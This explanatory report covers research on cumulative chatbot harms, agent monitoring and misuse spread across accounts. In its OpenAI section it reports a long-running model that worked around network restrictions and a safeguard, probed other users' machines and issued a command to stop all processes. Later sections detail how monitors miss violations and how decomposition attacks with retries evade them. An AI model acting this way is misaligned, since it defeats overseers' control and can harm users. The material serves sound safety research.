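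In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. Yet sadness at the end of conversations, the trial's measure of separation distress, rose by about two points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of that rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. People also felt less understood over time, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

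This is some evidence of attachment without much reward, but the trial did not show that anyone became ill. Kirk and colleagues also conclude that short-term preferences of the kind developers use in training overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. A training signal that scores one reply at a time can't reflect a preference that fades by the twentieth conversation.

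In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes almost every day for three weeks, while others played word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Chatbot users did report a greater desire to connect with others after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the third.

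How a chatbot behaves may matter more than whether people use one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. In one, people sought personal advice every other day for three weeks from a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, and a fourth group used no AI. The paper reports that flattery made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. Agreeing with a user about a quarrel can be reasonable on any single day, so this effect is difficult to find by grading individual replies.

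The best evidence that a chatbot can do harm without producing unsafe text comes from an experiment in which people stopped using AI assistants. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. (A standard deviation measures how much people normally differ from one another.) The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some described asking friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2 percent of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Even a safe answer to a question about a spreadsheet can therefore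 replace a conversation with a colleague.

The effect was small, and two weeks without AI made no significant difference to mood or general well-being. Participants knew which group they were in, which can influence answers about loneliness. Two weeks after the trial the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, but only 76 percent of the two-week group and 66 percent of the one-day group answered that survey. The trial included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so its results may not apply to those who depend on AI most.

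Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year. It linked sustained companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. Many participants dropped out. Participants also chose for themselves to use the service, so other events in their lives could explain the link. Among those who kept using chatbots, four measures of earlier use had almost no direct association with later well-being.

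### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether eight weeks of influence has more effect than one conversation, as it should if harm simply builds up with time. The study followed 3,160 people who used a chatbot the researchers had built. After four ordinary weeks, one group spent eight weeks with a version secretly instructed to argue against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

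| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income | 54 in each conversation that mentioned it | 212 in total |

The one-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, with a 95 percent interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The effect on the broader attitude scale was barely statistically significant. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth over time.

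Much of the difference comes from how little persuasion the covert group received. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added a daily news story and suggested topics to create more openings. But adjusting for the people who never got the covert argument raises the estimated effect to only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

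Timing exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation right after it, but many people in the covert group had last read an argument days or weeks before. In a separate test on attitudes to social media, the effect of a slanted chatbot fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations over three weeks.

The experiment is good evidence that more weeks of use do not necessarily mean more harm. It is weaker evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night about the same fear, because that person's use is both heavy and prolonged. Opinions on basic income may also change differently from delusions or emotional attachments. Small effects can still matter across a large population, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge for a close election.

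Participants in the covert group were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. This limits covert persuasion, but the same limit may not apply to companionship, since relationship-seeking models made people more attached in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

### Measuring people as well as messages

A service can't rely on a count of hours or messages to protect its users. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI reduced loneliness more for people with older ChatGPT accounts, but their usual daily time on it made no difference. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment was highest with moderately relationship-seeking models and lower with the most intense ones. A reminder to take a break after a long session may be worthwhile, but many people at risk may never have a long session.

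Repeated questionnaires also make small effects easier to detect. With a single measurement, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, by the same kind of calculation as for gaps in approval rates. Zhao and colleagues found an effect of about that size with just over 300 in each group, partly because they measured the same people several times and compared the changes. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that long studies raise privacy and surveillance concerns, lose participants and may change how people talk to the chatbot.

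Trials of this size can't measure the rarest and most serious harms. If 0.15 percent of users show signs of suicidal intent in a given week, a group of 625 would include about one such user. Morrin and colleagues propose a different method for these cases. Clinicians would report episodes they suspect involve a chatbot, patients could consent to donate their transcripts, and researchers would link the transcripts to hospital admissions and other health records. With enough cases and a count of chatbot users, researchers could begin to estimate how often such episodes occur.

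The same article suggests that people recruited in this way could also take part in low-risk, supervised experiments that compare levels of flattery and ways of ending a worrying conversation. One version of a chatbot might refuse a request and stop, while another refuses but keeps talking until the user has contacted someone. The researchers would then ask participants about their sleep and social contact over the following days. A grader who reads only the transcripts might give both refusals the same score.

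## A long-running OpenAI agent and the monitoring of whole runs

An agent's record contains actions as well as messages, and an action can do damage before anyone reads the record. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes such a case inside the company. Staff had limited, monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, the same model that had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. It took unwanted actions that the existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

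### What the model did

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one internal test, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions were to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, after spending about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen the idea, and six later record entries cite it.

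In another case, someone asked the model to solve a problem. The model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions, and it tried to get them. After a safeguard blocked its first attempt, it kept working towards an outcome that nobody would have approved, through a series of steps that could each look acceptable on their own. It said openly, both in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning, that it was working around the safeguard.

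OpenAI made several changes before it restored limited access. It built new evaluations from the failures and gave users a clearer view of what a session had done. It also trained the model to remember its instructions, because its models had become worse at this in long runs. Finally, it added a monitor to supplement the approval of single actions. The monitor reads the trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

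### What the replay test showed

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity. In one of them, the model, for no good reason, explored other machines belonging to its user and tried unsuccessfully to reach some belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. A rating based on what the command was meant to do, instead of what it did, might have been more severe.

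The account gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of environments. If the replays contained 30 serious actions and the monitor caught them all, it could still be missing almost 10 percent of serious actions, by the calculation used earlier for tests with no failures. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, because its choices are partly random and the reconstruction was imperfect. A replay with no alerts may therefore mean only that the model didn't misbehave that time.

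OpenAI built the safeguards in response to these same failures, so the replays are weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle new kinds of failure. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, welcomes the decision to take the model down but compares repeatedly patching the latest problem to sitting on a time bomb. OpenAI agrees that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so it starts with limited access and watches closely. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. That is encouraging, but OpenAI relies partly on the monitor to find such cases and, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much its monitoring misses in open-ended real use.

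In August, OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The new safeguards include more monitoring of models' written reasoning, according to OpenAI's statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. By December, OpenAI was treating monitoring during training and deployment as one of three sources of evidence, along with fixed evaluations and adversarial audits (*How we measure alignment*, 2026).

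### Two meanings of "trajectory-level"

Researchers use "trajectory-level" for two different kinds of judgment. *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a family of small models from Shanghai AI Laboratory that check agents' records, defines it step by step. A trajectory is a list of steps t₁ to tₙ, each made up of an action and the result that came back:

the trajectory is unsafe ⇔ at least one step tᵢ is unsafe

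Many older guard models judge only the last reply in a conversation. If the bank's agent deletes a customer's records at step 4 and politely reports at step 9 that it has finished, such a model does not flag the deletion. *AgentDoG* judges all nine steps in context, so it can label the deletion unsafe because the customer never confirmed it. Its verdict on the whole run is still derived from its verdicts on the individual steps.

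Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, are interested in runs where that reduction seems to fail. In their definition, safety drift occurs when

safe(aₜ | contextₜ) = true for every action aₜ, but the run as a whole violates a safety property

In their example, an agent reads an internal document containing credentials, such as passwords or access keys, and then sends an email. This resembles the earlier rule about opening a customer's file.

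Whether the two definitions conflict on this run depends on how much of the earlier context the grader has. Dhodapkar and Pishori give the step check only the action's immediate context, so no step counts as unsafe even though the run as a whole does. A grader that also has the document can judge the email itself unsafe, in which case the run does contain an unsafe step.

The same method works for every formal safety property, because a grader with the whole run in memory can always mark as unsafe the step that makes the violation irreparable. For such properties, the practical question is what the monitor has to keep in memory. Memory can't help with the ruinous mortgage conversation until there is a rule for the grader to apply.

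OpenAI's two cases can be read the same way. Posting the contest result publicly was a single bad step, which anyone who remembered the instruction about Slack could recognise. The attempt to get the private solutions is closer to safety drift, because the steps made sense only as parts of a plan. A monitor needed a record of the earlier block to detect what the later steps were for.

### A rule that remembers one fact

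Some sequence rules need very little memory. Suppose the bank has an agent that investigates failed payments and emails summaries to partner companies. A monitor stores one bit, m, which starts at 0 and becomes 1 when the agent reads credentials. If m = 1 and the agent's next action would send anything outside the bank, the monitor stops the action and refers it to a person.

| Step | Proposed action | m before | Decision | m after |
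|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email a partner to ask for a payment reference | 0 | Allow | 0 |
| 2 | Read the payment log | 0 | Allow | 0 |
| 3 | Read a settings file that contains a password | 0 | Allow | 1 |
| 4 | Write a summary | 1 | Allow | 1 |
| 5 | Email the summary to the partner | 1 | Stop and ask | 1 |

Steps 1 and 5 are the same kind of action, and the monitor treats them differently only because of m. It doesn't have to store the transcript or infer the agent's intentions. It acts before the email goes out, so it can prevent a violation at a single step even when the violation depends on the whole sequence.

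But the rule blocks too many actions. Since m never returns to 0, an agent that reads a password on Monday can't send an email without approval for the rest of the week, even to confirm a meeting. The bank could have another check read each email and stop only those that reveal something secret, but that takes more work and adds the check's own errors. The monitor also has to recognise credentials when the agent encounters them. If the agent passes its summary to a second agent, the value of m has to go with it.

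Dhodapkar and Pishori track a more detailed state, which records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed (five levels), the most powerful kind of tool it has used (four levels) and how reversible its actions are (three levels). Twelve rules assign a risk level to each of the 60 combinations. Reading credentials alone counts as "elevated" risk, but reading them, using the network and acting irreversibly in the same run counts as a violation.

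Even this larger state can lose the order of events. Suppose the agent emails a partner, then reads a password, then permanently deletes a temporary file on its own machine. The state now combines credentials, network use and an irreversible action, so the rules report a violation, although nothing secret has left the bank. The one-fact rule tracks less but gets this case right, because it checks only emails sent after the password was read.

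### How well monitors judge agents' runs

Dhodapkar and Pishori used earlier runs to estimate how likely an agent at each risk level was to reach a violation within the next few steps. Their monitor uses separate estimates for four kinds of task and intervenes when the probability passes a threshold. The data came from 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office tasks, with 72 runs held back for testing. The monitor caught 36 of the 38 violating runs, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and flagged four of the 34 clean ones. A language model that judged each step alone caught 52.6 percent of violations and flagged 38.2 percent of clean runs. Showing it the three most recent actions raised these figures to 57.9 and 47.1 percent, so the extra context mostly led it to flag more runs of both kinds.

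The choice of tasks explains much of the monitor's success. All 100 runs on communication tasks counted as violations, as did 80 of the 100 on data handling, but only six of the 157 on system administration and debugging. A rule that flagged only communication and data-handling tasks, before they began, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8 percent) and flag 20 of the 171 clean runs (11.7 percent). The monitor's rates were almost the same, at 94.7 and 11.8 percent. The experiment therefore can't show that following the agent's state adds anything to knowing what kind of task it has.

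The labels are also rough because they are based mostly on tool names and file sensitivity. An email sent after the agent has read sensitive data can count as a leak even if the agent removed the sensitive parts first. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more varied test. It has 1,000 finished runs, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, averaging about nine turns each. To make a run, a program chooses where a risk comes from, how the agent fails and what harm results. A planner then turns them into a task, and other models simulate the user, the tools and the agent. Many scenarios have a safe and an unsafe version, and in some runs a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later. Five reviewers checked the whole set and changed five of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts.

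The main measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe runs that a monitor catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published figures.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | About 40% | 76.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.0% | About 18% | 74.9% |
| AgentDoG, 4 billion parameters | 88.9% | About 61% | 71.1% |
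| Flagging every run | 100% | 100% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.4 had the best F1 score, but it was only about ten points higher than flagging every run would get. Half the runs in the benchmark are unsafe, but unsafe sessions would be rare in practice, so nearly all of its flags would be false alarms, as with data leaks. Llama Guard 3, which Meta designed to screen conversations, caught only 3.8 percent of the unsafe runs. Newer models are now available and may do better.

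The monitors were much worse at explaining what had gone wrong. GPT-5.4 identified the type of failure in 13.5 percent of unsafe runs. Some of the categories are hard to tell apart, and human annotators agreed on them only 67.3 percent of the time, but GPT-5.4's rate was still far lower. This matters for a monitor like OpenAI's because a user whose session has just stopped needs to know what to look at.

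Even deciding whether a run is safe can be difficult. *AgentDoG* reports that four models from different companies judged each run in an earlier, 500-run version of *ATBench*. They disagreed on 227 runs, which two researchers then each reviewed independently. The AgentDoG model was right about 91.8 percent of runs in R-Judge, an older benchmark with about five turns per run, but only 64.0 percent in the 1,000-run *ATBench*. Longer runs probably contribute to the difference, along with delayed risks and a wider range of tools.

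A nine-turn run is still very short compared with that of an agent that works for days. OpenAI argues that evaluations should match the length and variety of runs in real use, and none of these benchmarks comes close for a long-running model. The test runs are also synthetic, and a fixed collection can't replace a deliberate search for an agent's failures.

### When to interrupt

Judging a run correctly after it has finished can help the developer, but it is too late to help a user whose files are already gone. A monitor that decides earlier has less evidence. For example, when an agent has just read a password, the monitor may not be able to tell whether the agent will leak it or use it to log in and do its job.

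Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PASTABench*, measure how well models choose the moment. Each of the benchmark's 1,139 runs has two marked turns: the first observable sign of risk, and the trigger, where continuing would cause irreversible harm. In one run, an agent is deleting files when a warning shows that some of them are tagged as critical assets. That is the first sign. The trigger is the agent's later command to delete the whole batch without confirmation. A well-timed interruption satisfies

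first sign ≤ interruption < trigger

To create the runs, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 play an agent that put efficiency before safety, in an environment that reported changes without explicit warnings about hazards. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro independently marked the two turns, and human reviewers agreed with 90.4 percent of the annotations. The tested model reads each run turn by turn and chooses whether to continue or interrupt.

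GPT-4o did best, with 40.74 percent of its interruptions counted as perfect. The standard is strict because the monitor must also name the right kind of risk. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it made the first set of annotations. Across all 16 models, an average of 46.6 percent of interruptions came too early and less than 1 percent came too late.

The low rate of late interruptions is less impressive than it looks, because a monitor that always stopped the agent at the first turn would never be late. Every run in *PASTABench* contains a hazard, so the benchmark can't measure ordinary false alarms on harmless runs. Counting early interruptions is only a partial substitute.

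Alarming words caused some of the early interruptions. Sun and colleagues replaced terms such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife" with neutral ones throughout the benchmark. After this change, 115 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's early interruptions became well timed, but only 27 of those by QwQ-32B did, although that open model had interrupted too early about as often. Smaller models also tended to miss dangers described without such words, such as pressure building up in an overheated laboratory steriliser. A monitor that reacts to the word "transfer" would interrupt a large share of legitimate tasks at a bank.

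Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, a different paper from the similarly named *TRACE*, train a monitor to update its estimate after every step:

qₜ = probability that the whole run will turn out unsafe, given its first t steps

A separate language model reads the run, and the monitor uses that model's internal activations to track changes in risk. Labelling every step by hand would be expensive, so each complete run in the training data is simply labelled safe or unsafe. Training pushes the risk estimate down at every step of a safe run. In an unsafe run, it pushes the estimate up gently at first and harder later, because the early steps may look the same as those of a safe run.

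An alternative version, which treated every step of an unsafe run as unsafe from the start, shows why the gradual approach matters. On the researchers' test runs from the 1,000-run benchmark, it warned before the end in 86.9 percent of unsafe runs, compared with 41.4 percent for the standard version. But only 56.6 percent of its early warnings were correct, compared with 75.9 percent for the standard version. Nearly half the test runs were unsafe, so random warnings would have been correct about half the time. Reporting only the share of unsafe runs that got an early warning would therefore make the worse monitor look about twice as good.

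In one published example, an agent collected information about sales prospects, stored personal details, used access tokens and then started a payment without confirmation. The estimate in *TRACES* rose sharply at step 6, before the payment, while AgentDoG's rose closer to the end. The example shows that an early warning is possible. But the early steps could also belong to an ordinary sales task, and the example doesn't show how often such a warning would be wrong.

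The right moment depends on what the next action could do. If q is the probability of harm, H the loss that a pause would prevent and C the cost of pausing, the bank should pause when

q × H > C

Suppose a pause costs $20 of an employee's time. If the next action is a payment that could lose $10,000, a pause is worthwhile when the chance of that loss is above 0.2 percent. If the agent is about to save a private draft that could do at most $10 of damage, a pause isn't worthwhile even if the damage is certain. The bank can therefore let a doubtful run continue through reversible steps while it gathers more evidence, then use a much lower risk threshold for pausing just before a payment or an outside email.

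Because a paused session can resume where it stopped, C is lower than if the monitor had to end the session and lose the work. OpenAI's monitor can therefore act on weaker evidence than one that can only shut the agent down.

### The costs of reading everything

A monitor that rereads the full record before every action must read far more as the run gets longer. The runs in *ATBench* average about 440 tokens per turn. At that rate, the record would contain 440,000 tokens after 1,000 turns, but the monitor would have read about 220 million in total. Storing the results of earlier reading can save much of this work. A compact state saves more. Dhodapkar and Pishori report that checking theirs takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond per step, while a language model takes about 0.6 seconds to judge a step.

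A compact state, like a safety summary, can leave out a detail that becomes important later. A language model that monitors the entire record may lose track of early instructions, as OpenAI's long-running model did, so it may make sense to keep the user's instructions separately and show them to the monitor at every check. The full record can also contain weeks of customers' data, which the bank then has to protect.

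OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system. Probes read the model's internal activations, a second model reviews its behaviour, and an agent investigates, followed by further automated investigation and human review. Layers can save money if the cheap ones examine everything and pass on only what looks suspicious. But a case then reaches a person only if every earlier layer passes it on. If each of three automatic layers passes on 95 percent of the serious cases it receives, only about 86 percent reach a person.

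False interruptions accumulate over a long run too. Suppose a monitor checks a safe session at every step and wrongly pauses it at 0.5 percent of checks, with independent errors. A nine-step session has about a 4 percent chance of at least one false pause, while a 500-step session has a 92 percent chance. A user who leaves an agent working overnight may find in the morning that it stopped after ten minutes. If this happens often, the user may start approving every alert without reading it, and the monitor will then offer little protection even when its alerts are correct.

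OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt less often. To judge whether that tuning is safe, outsiders would need the number of false pauses per hour of work and the share of serious actions the monitor catches before they take effect, measured on runs as long as the real ones. They would also need to know how far back the monitor's memory goes. If it resets with each session, an agent that reads a password today and sends an email tomorrow passes both checks. Even a memory that covers all of one user's sessions misses a task split across several accounts.

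## Harmful tasks divided among many accounts

Suppose a fraudster gets three answers from the bank's assistant, each through a different account. Real customers ask for each answer every day, and no single answer is much use to a criminal. But the fraudster can combine all three on their own computer to carry out a convincing fraud. OpenAI's safety summaries cover one user across chats, and its agent monitor covers one session, so neither would link the three accounts.

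Researchers call this a decomposition attack. Training that scores single answers can still work as intended, because no answer contains the complete script, but the fraudster doesn't need the whole script in one answer.

Attackers have already used this approach. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty victims and split the work into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

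### What the service can't see

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, distinguish two ways of grouping requests. A **linkable group** is a set of requests that the service can connect, for example through an account, their timing or their route through the network. An **access coalition** is the person who holds a set of answers, or the people who share them. The fraudster at the bank is one coalition with three linkable groups, while a family that shares a login may be one linkable group with several coalitions.

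Sun and colleagues imagine an ideal monitor to find the limit of what any monitor could do. It has unlimited computing power and every request so far from every user. It also has data on which requests the service can link and what each answer would contribute to each harmful task. The only information it lacks is which answers are later brought together.

That one gap is enough to defeat it:

1. Three accounts ask for A, B and C, one each.
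2. In one world, a single fraudster controls all three accounts and combines the answers. In another, the accounts belong to three customers who have never met.
3. The service's records are identical in both worlds, down to the wording, order and timing of the requests.
4. The monitor therefore makes the same decisions in both. (If it decides partly at random, the odds are the same.)
5. If it releases all three answers, it enables the fraud in the first world. If it blocks one, it wrongs an innocent customer in the second.

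The data-leak experiment had the same problem when leaking and clean transcripts were identical, but the bank could tell them apart by checking its own customer records or running the request again. Here, the missing fact is outside the service, and a second run would give the same result in both worlds. Reading the model's draft answers or internal activations doesn't help either, because the service computes them from requests that are the same in both worlds.

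The argument applies to attackers who leave no clues. Real attackers may leave some, such as three accounts that always become active in the same minute, and the ideal monitor can use any such clue.

### When ordinary users are recognisable

A monitor's performance depends on who else asks for A, B and C. Suppose the same business customers have asked for B every week for years. A request for B from a new account then stands out, and the bank can block it while still serving the regular customers. Sun and colleagues calculate that when ordinary requests fall into stable groups like this, a monitor could stop every attack while wrongly blocking about 0.8 percent of the ordinary requests for the same things.

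If ordinary customers also use new accounts that look like the fraudster's, any added protection blocks more of those customers by mistake. Stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5 percent of their requests. If the monitor may block at most 1 percent of those requests, even an ideal one would let about 94 percent of attacks succeed. Across 800 random arrangements between the two extremes, a monitor that distrusted new accounts let through a median of 80 percent of attacks at the same limit.

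These figures are for an attacker who gets one attempt at each part of the task. A blocked attacker can usually try again, so the monitor has to block every attempt. It then blocks repeated attempts by similar-looking customers just as often, which uses up its 1 percent allowance. In the favourable case, the attacker's success rate rises from zero with one attempt to 37 percent with two and 92 percent with sixteen. The bank can avoid this rise by counting each blocked customer only once, but those customers are still blocked repeatedly.

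Attackers also learn from each decision which requests get through. In simulations, an attacker that adapted this way typically succeeded 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 47.2 percent for one that didn't. The bank learns much less, since nobody tells it whether a person it blocked was a fraudster. As attempts multiply, the attacker becomes nearly certain to succeed unless the bank always refuses some essential part of the task, which also means refusing every ordinary customer who looks the same.

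### Ten policies and 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues tested these limits on 91 artificial programming tasks with a harmful purpose, which they ran only in a closed environment. Commercial models refused each task as a whole, and a smaller model without safeguards couldn't complete it alone. But the commercial service answered requests for the separate parts, 365 in all. The researchers also collected 11,393 benign requests for the same parts and checked that the answers worked equally well.

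The comparison covered ten policies. One did nothing, two judged only the current request, six also used earlier requests, and one was given exact information about what each request would provide. To be acceptable, a policy could wrongly block at most 1 percent of the matched requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. None of the ten stopped the attacks while staying within both limits. The table also includes a hypothetical monitor that is told who combines the answers.

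| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Best realistic policy within both caps | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Exact knowledge, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |
| Exact knowledge, a separate record for each linkable group | 100% | 0% |
| Hypothetical monitor that knows who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

Both policies with exact knowledge fail. The one that keeps a single record for everyone treats unrelated users as if they were working together, and the one that keeps separate records doesn't connect the fraudster's accounts to each other.

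The researchers also ran tests with 11 families of tasks not used to build the defences. When many ordinary users wanted the same parts, every policy within the caps let at least 99 percent of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second. In a more favourable check, two simple policies stayed within the caps and held first-attempt success to about 9 percent and zero. A second attempt raised both figures to about 99 percent.

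Several of the monitors used a language model with only 2 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably recognise the parts of a task more reliably. But most of the policies could tell requests for those parts from unrelated traffic. They failed to tell an attacker's request from an ordinary user's request for the same part, and a stronger model can't supply the information needed to do that.

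A more serious limitation is that public data don't reveal who combines answers, so Sun and colleagues had to decide how ordinary users' accounts were arranged. The test shows what happens in the hard case, but not how often that case occurs on a real service.

### Finding related requests across accounts

Brown and colleagues are more hopeful. Their monitor groups similar conversations from different accounts:

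1. A standard monitor gives each conversation a suspicion score.
2. Software converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its content, and adds it to the nearest cluster of similar conversations.
3. If the conversation looks suspicious, or its cluster has accumulated enough evidence, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to refuse the current request.

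The last step is slow but rarely runs, so about 99 percent of requests take hardly any longer than with a standard monitor. The researchers hid divided security exercises among benign conversations, mostly with coding and web agents. A campaign is all the parts of one divided task.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
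| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage persists but narrows as benign traffic grows very large. The selected results in the table don't clearly show this narrowing, partly because the refusal rates differ, but both monitors catch much less in the larger stream. A popular service would have far more than 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. Even the lowest refusal rate in the table would mean 14,700 refusals per million benign conversations.

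Six red-teamers then attacked the monitor for two months with full access to its workings. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variants of the same attack across accounts. The red team found ways to spread related requests across clusters, which led to improvements. Brown and colleagues still say that the monitor "does not solve" distributed misuse, since a determined attacker can hide the evidence.

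The two studies are compatible. The clustering monitor, which works across accounts, needs the parts of an attack to resemble one another and look at least slightly suspicious. In the test by Sun and colleagues, innocent users also ask for exactly the same parts, so similarity is poor evidence that one person is behind the requests. Sun and colleagues tested an adapted version of this monitor, and it blocked nothing at the setting chosen to respect the caps.

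The studies also define success differently. Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught once the monitor refuses any harmful request. Sun and colleagues count an attack as stopped only if the attacker never obtains some essential part. A fraudster who gets one refusal and returns with a new account could therefore count as caught under Brown's definition and successful under Sun's. The clustering monitor was also allowed more mistakes, since even a refusal rate of 1.47 percent is nearly three times the 0.5 percent cap on unrelated traffic.

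A bank could reasonably use such a monitor against careless or repetitive attackers, but it shouldn't assume the monitor will stop careful ones. When a vendor claims that its monitor stops divided attacks, the bank should ask which requests the monitor groups together and why those groups should match the people who combine the answers. It should also ask for results from tests that include attackers who return after being blocked, along with matched benign requests.

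A case Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 was much closer to the favourable end for detection. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. A typical prompt looked harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times. Anthropic also had other evidence, including shared payment methods, coordinated timing, network addresses and reports from other companies. Tasks in the 91-task test had four parts on average, and a task with so few parts leaves a much fainter pattern.

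### Missing context and the value of refusals

Even a perfect record of requests may not show what someone will do with the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that this is why safety against misuse can't be a property of a model alone. In their main example, a phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To reliably avoid writing such emails, a model would also have to refuse to write ordinary business emails.

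They allow some exceptions, such as sexual abuse images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. For those, one output is enough to judge the harm, and training the model to refuse makes sense. They also say red-teaming and safety training are useful for other purposes, but defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model.

The essay suggests that reviewing whole accounts afterwards is easier than judging each query as it arrives, because an analyst can examine hundreds of queries and sometimes evidence from an actual attack. Seeing many queries from one account helps less when a task is divided among accounts, since each may contain only one harmless part. Evidence from an attack can still help a great deal, because it comes from outside the service's records and may reveal which accounts worked together.

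Developers accept much of the argument about context. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to fix the code or someone who wants to attack it. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests and uses classifiers to look for suspicious activity. The argument for these measures is that they make misuse harder even when they can't prevent it.

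Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offers some support. The company investigated malicious cyber operations between December 2025 and August 2026 and found none that used its Fable or Mythos models. It says these models' safeguards "greatly reduce" their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The finding is weak evidence because Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, and it would be most likely to miss harmful tasks divided well among many accounts.

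The screening stage of the 91-task study is more direct evidence that refusals create work for attackers. Sun and colleagues started with 491 tasks that commercial models refused when asked for the whole task. Even with no monitor, asking once for each part produced a working result for only 262 of them. A persistent attacker would probably succeed on more, but wouldn't have needed to divide the tasks if the models hadn't refused them.

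### Identity checks and authorisation

To counter harmful tasks divided among many accounts, a service needs evidence about who is behind the accounts, or a way to make new ones hard to obtain. Identity checks can provide both. 新智元's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese article from June 2026, describes a rule on OpenAI's developer platform that lets one identity document verify only one organisation every 90 days. A person with a single document would need nearly five years to verify 20 organisations.

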